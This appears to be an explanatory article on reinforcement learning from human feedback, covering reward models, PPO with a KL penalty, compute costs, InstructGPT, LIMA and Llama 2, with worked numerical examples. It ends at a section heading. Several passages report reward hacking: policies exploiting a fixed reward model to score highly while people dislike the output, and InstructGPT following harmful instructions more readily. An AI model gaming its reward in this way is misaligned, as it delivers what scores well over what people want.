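# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as the main alignment method for language models, and its engineering cost

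## How human comparisons are used to train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to write responses that people prefer. People compare responses to the same prompt. Developers train a second model to predict which response people will pick, then train the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly. They use RLHF during post-training, the phase that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. It is one of the methods that turn a text predictor into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude.

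Researchers first used human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs, and then to improve machine-written summaries. Most later work builds on *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), in which OpenAI applied the method to the language model GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. The pipeline begins with a pretrained model and has three steps: training on example answers, fitting a model of human preferences, and reinforcement learning.

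### Predicting text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. The tokens available to a model make up its vocabulary, which contains about 32,000 tokens in Meta's early Llama models (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, *RLHF Deciphered*, 2024). Given some text, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a response, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. RLHF raises this probability for some responses and lowers it for others.

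Pretraining sets these probabilities by having the model predict existing text, much of it from the web. At each position, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it, and the model learns a great deal of grammar, factual knowledge and common sense.

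A pretrained language model does not reliably learn to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" by asking the same about Germany and then Italy, as a list of quiz questions on a web page could. Lambert also prompted a large pretrained Llama model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with unrelated text about executive orders, online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A post-trained model built on the same base gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

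Both models had the knowledge, but developers had trained them for different tasks. Ouyang and colleagues describe the next-token objective as "misaligned" with the goal of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. For many tasks, developers can't train directly on the user's goal because nobody can write it down as a formula. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of humour, since a person can tell whether a reply is funny without being able to state criteria that a program could check. They distinguish two ways around the problem. Developers can collect examples of good behaviour and train the model to imitate them, or they can try to infer what people want from their judgements and train the model to pursue that. The classic pipeline uses the first method to prepare the model for the second.

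### Supervised fine-tuning on example answers

The imitation step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, whom they call labelers, through Upwork and Scale AI and had them write good answers to prompts. The training set covered about 13,000 prompts. Labelers wrote most of these because the project needed prompts phrased as instructions to start with, and customers of the original GPT-3 seldom wrote them.

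The loss is the same −log p as in pretraining, with two practical changes that Lambert describes. Special marker tokens separate the user's words from the assistant's, so the model learns where a response begins and ends. The training program also ignores the loss on the prompt, so the model learns to produce answers rather than to predict questions.

SFT is enough to get a model answering, but how well a model imitates its examples is a limited measure of quality. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, with loss on held-out examples getting worse. Yet training for more passes (they used 16) improved the scores that people gave to the responses, so a model could get worse at predicting a labeler's exact words while producing answers that readers rated higher. SFT also shows the model only one acceptable answer to each prompt, token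 by token, and never a bad answer to avoid. RLHF scores whole responses, rewarding good ones and penalizing bad ones.

### Collecting comparisons

The practical reason for collecting comparisons is that people usually find it easier to recognise the better of two answers than to write a good one. In the InstructGPT project, a labeler ranked four to nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the dataset's roughly 33,000 prompts produced many times that number of comparisons. Most of the responses came from the SFT models, so the labelers were judging the kind of text that the model would write at the start of reinforcement learning.

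Other projects have used graded scales, on which a labeler marks one response as slightly or strongly better. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce these grades to a choice between the two responses before training. The preferred response only has to be better than the alternative, so a pair of wrong answers can still be informative if one is less wrong.

The data are noisy. Labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so labelers had to guess what each customer had meant. For the training data, labelers were instructed to put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm when the two conflicted. Ouyang and colleagues therefore say that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their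 labelers and researchers, and they make no claim about human values in general.

### From comparisons to a score

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, and comparisons do not directly provide one. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and assumes that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength:

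P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Scores are easier to work with if they can take any value, so let p = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) then gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a three-point lead gives about 0.95.

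The reward model is a language model that produces r. Developers typically take the SFT model, remove the layer that outputs token probabilities and put in its place a small layer that outputs a single number after the last token of the response. They then adjust the weights to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

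Suppose the reward model gives two responses scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The predicted probability that a labeler prefers the first is σ(1.2 − 0.2), or about 0.73. If the labeler does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeler prefers the other response, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude equal to the predicted probability of the outcome that did not happen, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong therefore change it the most.

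The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would have produced the same probability and the same loss, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all the scores so that the labelers' own example answers averaged zero. Labelers compare only responses to the same prompt, so their choices don't determine how the score of a good poem should relate to the score of a good summary.

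The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that preferences are consistent, so people who prefer A to B and B to C should tend to prefer A to C. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that people may instead prefer C to A when different qualities decide different comparisons, and that people with different tastes disagree in ways that a single score cannot represent. The reward model still gives each response only one score. This probably loses little for prompts like "summarise this email" and more for questions on which reasonable people differ.

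Even so, the fitted models predict labelers' choices fairly well, given how often labelers disagree. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the unfamiliar group with 69.6%. The first figure is about the rate at which labelers agreed with each other, so a reward model probably could not have learned much more from these comparisons, although a better one might still have done better on new kinds of response.

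When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass because each response appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. This also reduced computation, because the model scored each of the nine responses once instead of rescoring them for each of the 36 pairs. The team used a reward model with 6 billion weights throughout, even for a language model with 175 billion, because the smaller size saved a lot of computation and they had found that training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

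### Reinforcement learning against the score

The third step uses only prompts, about 31,000 for InstructGPT, without human answers or rankings. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a response to each prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. In reinforcement learning terms, each new token is an action, but the reward model scores only the finished response.

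The policy is meant to do well on the following objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π generates to it, and E is the average over many prompts and responses. The first term is therefore the average score from the reward model, and training on it alone would push the policy towards the responses that the reward model scores highest.

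The second term holds the policy back. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, usually the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and it is zero when the two are identical. In practice the training program estimates it from the policy's own responses, by averaging

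log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the response has become. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation, fitted to a limited range of text, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from that range.

The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If a response scores 1.2 and the policy is now 7.4 times as likely to write it as the reference model is, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 7.4, which is about 2. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 and the score drops to 1.0. With β at 1, the penalty would be 2, which is more than the original score.

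The objective has an exact solution, set out by Raheja and Pochhi. The best possible policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales the results to sum to one. If the reference model assigns equal probability to the earlier two responses, which scored 1.2 and 0.2, then with β at 1 the ideal policy writes the first 2.7 times as often as the second. This 73 to 27 split matches the labelers' predicted preference. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000 to one. Without any penalty, all the probability would go to the highest-scoring response for each prompt, and the model's writing would lose its variety.

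Nobody can compute this ideal policy directly, because the rescaling requires a sum over every response the model could write. Reinforcement learning approaches it by sampling. The policy generates some responses, the program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly.

### What the computers have to do

Large language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many multiplications at once. A forward pass runs tokens through the model to produce probabilities or a score. Writing a response and scoring it require only forward passes. Training also requires a backward pass, which works back through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass.

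This work is limited by a GPU's memory capacity, which is how much the memory can hold, and its memory bandwidth, which is how fast the chip can read from it. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a technical blog, lists 288 gigabytes and 20 terabytes per second for Nvidia's Rubin generation. At that speed, reading the whole memory once takes a little under 15 milliseconds. A model with 175 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 350 gigabytes and does not fit on one such chip.

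When a language model reads a prompt, all the tokens are available at the start, so the GPU can process them in parallel. Writing a response, called decoding, goes one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a guide from the Belgian chip-research institute imec, explains that prompt reading is limited by arithmetic speed because it uses each byte read from memory for many operations, while decoding is limited by memory bandwidth because it hardly reuses the bytes.

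The software stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache so that it does not have to process the whole text again for every new token. The cache takes up additional memory and grows with each token. Responses served together can share each read of the model's weights, but imec notes that each response still needs its own KV cache.

Developers divide the work among GPUs in three main ways, and large training runs often combine them. Data parallelism puts a copy of the model on each GPU, or group of GPUs, and gives each copy different examples. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer among several GPUs. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different GPUs, which pass their results along in sequence.

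### Several models and new text at every iteration

The first two steps of the pipeline are ordinary training jobs for this machinery. Each trains one model on an existing dataset. People or earlier models have already written the responses, so the program can process whole responses in parallel.

Reinforcement learning uses more models at once. Lambert counts two in the simplest setup, the policy and the reward model. The KL penalty requires a third, the reference model, and PPO adds a critic, which estimates the reward still to come from a partly written response. InstructGPT's largest policy and its reference copy had 175 billion weights each. With a reward model and a critic of 6 billion each, and two bytes per weight, the four models take up about 724 gigabytes, not counting the KV cache or the extra memory training requires.

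The objective also averages over responses from the current policy. After an update, the old responses come from a slightly different model, so the standard method is to generate a new batch. A 500-token response takes about 500 forward passes through the policy, one after another. The reward model and the reference model can then each process the finished text in a single pass, before the policy's weights are updated and the next batch begins.

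## Why RLHF became the main alignment method

RLHF takes more data, more models and more computing than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, so developers needed good reasons to use it. Their case comes down to four claims:

1. Predicting the next token is the wrong objective for an assistant.
2. People can judge answers more easily than they can write ideal ones or state a rule for scoring them.
3. A reward model can turn a limited number of judgements into scores for any number of new responses.
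4. The improvement is large, and it costs little compared with pretraining.

Experiments between 2017 and 2022 support all four reasons to some degree. None of the main experiments tested whether spending the same money on better example answers would have worked as well.

### The trouble with imitation

SFT keeps the next-token loss of pretraining and changes only the text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives several reasons why this loss can cause problems. The loss doesn't separate serious errors from trivial ones, so it may penalize an invented fact no more than a different choice of synonym. It pushes the model to imitate every example, including the badly written ones. It also trains the model only to continue human text, but in use the model has to continue its own, and one early mistake can lead to more.

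An OpenAI team training models to summarise Reddit posts tested whether the probability a supervised model gives a summary tracks its quality. The researchers compared these probabilities with people's preferences between pairs of summaries. When both summaries came from models trained with human feedback, people preferred the more probable one at most 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A reward model's scores matched people's preferences 62% of the time. Making the supervised model larger did not reliably help.

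Probability is a poor guide for choosing between summaries that are already decent, but imitation can still help a model get to that point. When Ouyang and colleagues compared ways of making GPT-3 follow instructions, labelers liked the models trained with reinforcement learning most, followed by the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt, and raw GPT-3. A good part of the gain came from changing the text in the prompt or training data while keeping the next-token prediction loss, which was supposedly the wrong one.

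### Judging instead of writing

The argument for training on human comparisons predates chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train programs on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't demonstrate it. One such task was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, which is hard to steer by hand and hard to reward with a formula. The researchers instead watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. After about 900 choices, made in less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright. The researchers used comparisons because people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them.

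The obvious alternative to human judgement of summaries is an automatic measure such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE matched labelers' judgements about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but about 50% of the time on the better summaries from models trained with human feedback. Optimising for ROUGE also produced worse summaries than optimising for a reward model.

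Meta's researchers ran into the limits of written examples while building the chat model described in *Llama 2* (2023). They stopped after collecting 27,540 example answers. In a check of 180 examples, the SFT model's answers were often as good as the human-written ones, so the researchers shifted their effort to comparisons and gathered about 1.4 million. They argue that a model trained by imitation can't write better than the most skilled annotator and picks up the habits of the worst, whereas people can criticise writing they couldn't have produced. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, makes the related point that ethical nuance and context are hard to encode in example answers.

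Some direct evidence suggests that training on human comparisons can make a model's responses better than those of human writers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic hired professional writers to play the assistant in conversations. Crowdworkers preferred the RLHF model's responses to the writers' about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn that the result may not represent real-world tasks.

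Judgements that are easy to make can still be unreliable. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between their crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers. If one response in each pair really is better, and labelers make mistakes independently and at the same rate, 73% agreement means that each labeler picks the better response about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). A reward model fitted to many thousands of such choices can average out much of this random error.

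Many of the disagreements are also about close calls, where a wrong choice does little harm. Labelers at Meta marked how strongly they preferred a response. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted 81% of their choices when they called one response significantly better, and 55% when they called the difference negligible or were unsure. Humans also agreed with each other more often when the difference was clearer.

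Mistakes that labelers share are more serious, because collecting more data doesn't remove them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found one when they used 60,000 human labels to train OpenAI's GPT-2 to write summaries. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labelers liked summaries made by copying the source's first three sentences even more than the model's.

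The researchers had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. Copying wasn't what they had meant by a good summary, but it did keep the summaries truthful. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a supervised model.

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier project, responded by supervising their labelers more closely. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and collected comparisons in large batches, which made quality easier to control. Labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Close supervision works when the researchers know what a good answer looks like and labelers have time to check for it. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers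 to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken links.

### Making a few judgements go a long way

Reinforcement learning needs far more feedback than people can supply. A program may need thousands of hours of play to learn an Atari game well. Christiano and colleagues had people compare a small sample of clips and let a reward model score the rest, so people saw less than 1% of what the programs did.

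On eight simulated robot tasks, programs trained on 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as programs trained on the task's true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The programs matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but the one trained on Q*bert never got past the first level. The researchers estimated that one Atari run cost about $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and $25 in computing. Because the two costs were so close, cutting the number of comparisons further would not have saved much.

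Ziegler and colleagues applied the same idea to text. They trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. For each style, people picked the best of four continuations about 5,000 times. Training then used about two million new continuations, 400 for every human choice. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. Collecting 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made little difference.

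Stiennon and colleagues tested the method on a harder task, summarizing Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 comparisons and used them to train models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Some of this difference reflects length, since the models trained with feedback wrote longer summaries. For the larger model, length explained about a third of the advantage over supervised learning.

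The reward model also generalized to other kinds of text. Its training comparisons all came from Reddit, but Stiennon and colleagues tested it on summaries of news articles. The larger version agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labelers agreed with one another (66.9%).

A reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the human comparisons at the start of training, their Pong program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally repeated endlessly. Similarly, a language model optimized too heavily against a fixed reward model produces responses that score highly but that people dislike.

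Developers therefore keep paying for new comparisons as the policy changes. Bai and colleagues gathered about 160,000. While collecting the last 22,000, they updated the reward model and the policy roughly once a week for about five weeks and had crowdworkers judge the newest versions. Meta also collected comparisons in weekly batches.

A single reward score also has to cover different qualities. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. A model trained on a mixture could handle both, and larger models handled the mixture better. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety and combined their scores.

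### What InstructGPT gained

Ouyang and colleagues extended RLHF from single tasks to the full range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent. About 46% of the prompts asked for new text, such as a story, and only 4% asked for a summary. Despite this broader scope, the project used only about 40 labelers.

The best-known InstructGPT result is that labelers preferred its 1.3-billion-weight model to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Comparisons between models that all have 175 billion weights show more clearly where the gain came from.

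| InstructGPT compared with | Labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, a public collection of language tasks | 79% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, another public collection | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the labelers' example answers (SFT) | 73% |

Raw GPT-3 was a weak baseline for InstructGPT because it hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Adding worked examples to its prompt narrowed the gap considerably. The main test also used prompts that customers had written for early InstructGPT models, but results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3, so the choice of prompts explains little of the gap.

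The comparison with SFT matters most to the case for RLHF. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73% of the time, a substantial gain over a model that had already learned from human-written answers. However, the gain reflects both the method and additional human data, since the SFT model was not trained on the comparisons. Overfitting to particular people is a less likely explanation, because labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

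Other results were mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarisation, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests.

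When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3. Without that request, it was no less toxic than GPT-3, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic. It had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones. This fits its training data, for which labelers prioritized helpfulness.

The model also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It hedged at length about what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty.

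### What it cost

After PPO training, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation. Researchers call this loss of other abilities an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high tax would give developers a reason to use models that are more capable but less aligned.

Their remedy was to keep some pretraining going. Alongside the PPO updates, the training program also updates the model to predict ordinary pretraining text, which adds a third term to the objective:

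maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E[log π(z)]

Here z is a passage of pretraining text, and γ sets the weight of the new term. Ouyang and colleagues call this variant PPO-ptx, and they usually mean this version when they write InstructGPT. The new term reduced the drops in performance on every test, and the model surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. It still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests. Labelers liked its responses about as much as those of the model trained without the new term. The team also tried raising β to hold the policy closer to the reference model, but this cut the reward significantly and never fully restored the lost abilities.

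Bai and colleagues found that the effect of RLHF on standard language tests depended on model size. It lowered their small models' scores but raised the average scores of those with 13 billion and 52 billion weights. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the largest InstructGPT model was bigger still and did get worse on some standard tests. The two teams used different data and mostly different tests.

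RLHF took little compute compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, training the largest SFT model took 4.9, and PPO-ptx took 60. A petaflop/s-day is the arithmetic done in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Reinforcement learning therefore needed about 1.6% as much arithmetic as pretraining, but about 12 times as much as SFT.

These figures leave out time GPUs spend waiting for data, so they understate the GPU time needed for inefficient work such as decoding. Stiennon and colleagues reported that, in their smaller project, reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days and collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labeling.

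Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT, including data collection and experimental runs, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had. Labelers preferred the smallest InstructGPT to a model more than 100 times its size, so RLHF was a much cheaper way to satisfy OpenAI's customers than building a larger model. RLHF was less clearly good value compared with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which cost even less.

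### Whether good examples would have been enough

A fair test of RLHF against imitation would spend the same amount on each. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run one, because their comparisons had cost too much for them to also collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human-written summaries for a supervised model. InstructGPT's comparison of RLHF with its SFT baseline didn't match spending either.

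Zhou, Liu and colleagues argued in *LIMA* (2023) that a small set of good examples is enough to fine-tune a language model. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these from question-and-answer sites and other online communities, wrote 200 in a uniform style, and adapted 50 from an existing dataset. Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Claude and 43% against GPT-4.

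Zhou and colleagues explain this with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a model can learn most of what alignment teaches from a few well-chosen examples.

The experiment supports part of this. LIMA beat a version of Alpaca that started from the same pretrained model and used 52,000 examples, so careful selection mattered more than quantity. The comparisons with DaVinci003, Bard, Claude and GPT-4 are harder to interpret because those systems started from different pretrained models. LIMA may have beaten DaVinci003 because its pretrained model was better. The team also did not apply RLHF to LIMA to test for further improvement. LIMA was also less dependable on sensitive requests. Its training set contained 13 examples of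 them, and it responded safely to 24 of 30 in the test, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

Meta's experience suggests that the case for imitation and the case for RLHF were both partly right. Its researchers found that a few tens of thousands of good examples worked better than millions of poorer ones, and they cite LIMA as a similar finding. They still used human comparisons, because their SFT model's responses had become about as good as those of the people writing the examples. Imitation can improve a model a lot cheaply, and RLHF is most useful once better examples become hard to get.

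### ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 2

OpenAI was the first to put the method into a widely used product. By January 2022 it had made InstructGPT the default model for its API customers, as Axios reported in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). It released ChatGPT that November and said it had trained the model with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in data collection.

ChatGPT made RLHF famous, but the chatbot's popularity is weak evidence of how much the method contributed. Developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. ChatGPT added training for dialogue and a free chat window that anyone could open. OpenAI didn't release a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning in the same window for comparison.

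The success gave other companies a reason to copy the method, which Ouyang and colleagues had published in detail. RLHF also had few competing methods at first. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, did not appear until 2023.

Anthropic was working on RLHF before ChatGPT came out, and soon changed the method. Its paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes using RLHF with human comparisons to train models to be helpful, then using feedback from an AI system to make them less harmful. Zhou and colleagues describe the early Claude as a product of this second approach, so it didn't learn from human comparisons alone.

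Many of Meta's Llama 2 researchers at first preferred supervised examples and thought reinforcement learning was unstable. They came to regard it as highly effective, particularly given its cost and the time it took. In human evaluations of helpfulness, the largest Llama 2 chat model won against ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and tied on 31.5%, so the two were about level.

Meta departed from InstructGPT by using a simpler procedure, rejection sampling, for the first four versions of its chat model. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and ordinary fine-tuning trains the policy on those responses. Meta added PPO only for the fifth version. By the third version, Meta's reward models already rated the chat model above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety, although they may have favoured Meta's own system. Much of Meta's gain from RLHF seems to have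 come from the comparisons and the reward model, before it used PPO.

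## The reinforcement learning loop and its four models

In Meta's rejection sampling, the policy trains only on the best response to each prompt. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also learns from the poor responses by making them less likely, and it can give some tokens in a response more credit than others. To do this, it uses a critic in addition to the policy, the reward model and the reference model.

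In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games, where a program often collects rewards as it goes. A language model receives its score only at the end of the response, so the algorithm needs a way to divide that score among many tokens. For each token the policy chooses, the state is the prompt plus the response so far.

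### One iteration

Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HybridFlow*, divide an iteration into three stages:

1. Generation: the policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. Scoring: the reward model gives each finished response a score, the reference model computes the probability it would have given each token, and the critic predicts the reward still to come at each token. Each of these takes a single forward pass.
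3. Training: the program turns these numbers into an advantage for each token, which says how much better or worse things went than the critic expected. It then updates the policy and the critic.

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) ran this loop to reproduce OpenAI's results on summarising Reddit posts. Each run used a million responses in batches of 512, or about 1,950 iterations, and made four updates per batch. Their best model had 6.9 billion weights, and GPT-3.5 judged its summaries better than human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

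### What each model is for

The policy is the model that developers want to use, and the other three exist only to train it.

The reward model scores new responses in place of human labelers. Each of Huang and colleagues' runs needed a million scores, more than ten times the number of human comparisons in their training set. Training requires these scores to determine which new responses to make more likely.

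The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from the reference model, which stays fixed during training. The policy can't serve as its own reference because its probabilities change with every update. Even with the penalty, the policy can still drift too far. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with their smallest model, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85. Those runs earned higher rewards than the others, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

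The critic estimates the expected score for a prompt, because a response's actual score is hard to interpret without one. A score of 0.4 is poor if the policy usually gets 1 on that prompt, but good if it usually gets −1. Training can work without a critic, but the updates are noisier unless something else supplies the expected score, such as the average over several responses to the same prompt.

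The reward model can't serve as the critic because it was trained to score only complete responses. For one response, Huang and colleagues show reward-model outputs of between about −7 and −2 at most of the earlier tokens and 0.65 at the end-of-text token, but only the last score is meaningful. The critic also has to predict how the current policy will finish the response, so its predictions must change as the policy improves.

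### A reward for each token

The program charges the KL penalty token by token and adds the reward model's score at the last one:

r_t = −β · [log π_old(y_t) − log π_ref(y_t)], plus R(x, y) if t is the last token

Here y_t is the token at position t, π_old is the policy that wrote the response, π_ref is the reference model, and R is the reward model's score. Each probability depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Adding up the rewards gives the score minus β times the log-ratio for the whole response. RLHF is designed to maximise the average of this total.

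Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) gives log-probabilities from GPT-2 that can serve as an example. The prompt is "usually" and the response is the three tokens ", he would". Suppose that earlier updates have moved the policy away from the reference model, the reward model gives the response 0.4, and β is 0.1.

| Token | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Difference | Reward |
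|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.32 | −3.65 | −0.33 | 0.03 |
| he | −5.00 | −5.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| would | −3.87 | −3.23 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

The policy now gives "would" a probability of 3.9%, up from 2.1%. The resulting penalty of 0.06 reduces the original 0.4 to 0.34. The comma has become less likely, so it receives a small bonus, even though the KL divergence, which averages over everything the policy might generate, is never negative.

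### Advantages

Almost all the reward in this example arrives with "would", but the earlier tokens helped to produce it. To share out the credit, the program looks at how the critic's prediction changed as each token appeared:

δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_t+1) − V(s_t)

V(s_t) is the critic's prediction just before token t, and the prediction after the last token is zero. The discount factor γ can make later rewards count for less, but developers usually set it to 1 for language models. The temporal-difference error, δ_t, is positive when the token leaves the response in a better position than the critic had predicted.

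Generalised advantage estimation, from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), adds up these errors from the current token onwards:

A_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_t+1 + (γλ)² · δ_t+2 + …

λ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much the advantage relies on the critic. With λ at 0, the advantage uses only the immediate change in prediction, so it has little noise but is wrong whenever the critic is. If λ and γ are both 1, the later predictions cancel out, and the advantage is the total reward from this token onwards minus V(s_t). That relies less on the critic but includes the randomness of every later token. Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.95.

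Suppose the critic predicts 0.20 after the prompt, 0.10 after the comma and 0.30 after "he". Then

δ for "," = 0.03 + 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.07

δ for "he" = 0.00 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20

δ for "would" = 0.34 + 0 − 0.30 = 0.04

It is easiest to work out the advantages backwards, adding 0.95 times the next token's advantage each time:

A for "would" = 0.04

A for "he" = 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.24

A for "," = −0.07 + 0.95 × 0.24 = 0.16

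The token "he" gets the most credit because the critic's prediction rose sharply when it appeared. The comma lowered the prediction but still gets a positive advantage, because the rest of the response did well. With λ at 0, the comma's advantage would have been −0.07, and training would have made the comma less likely.

### Updating the policy

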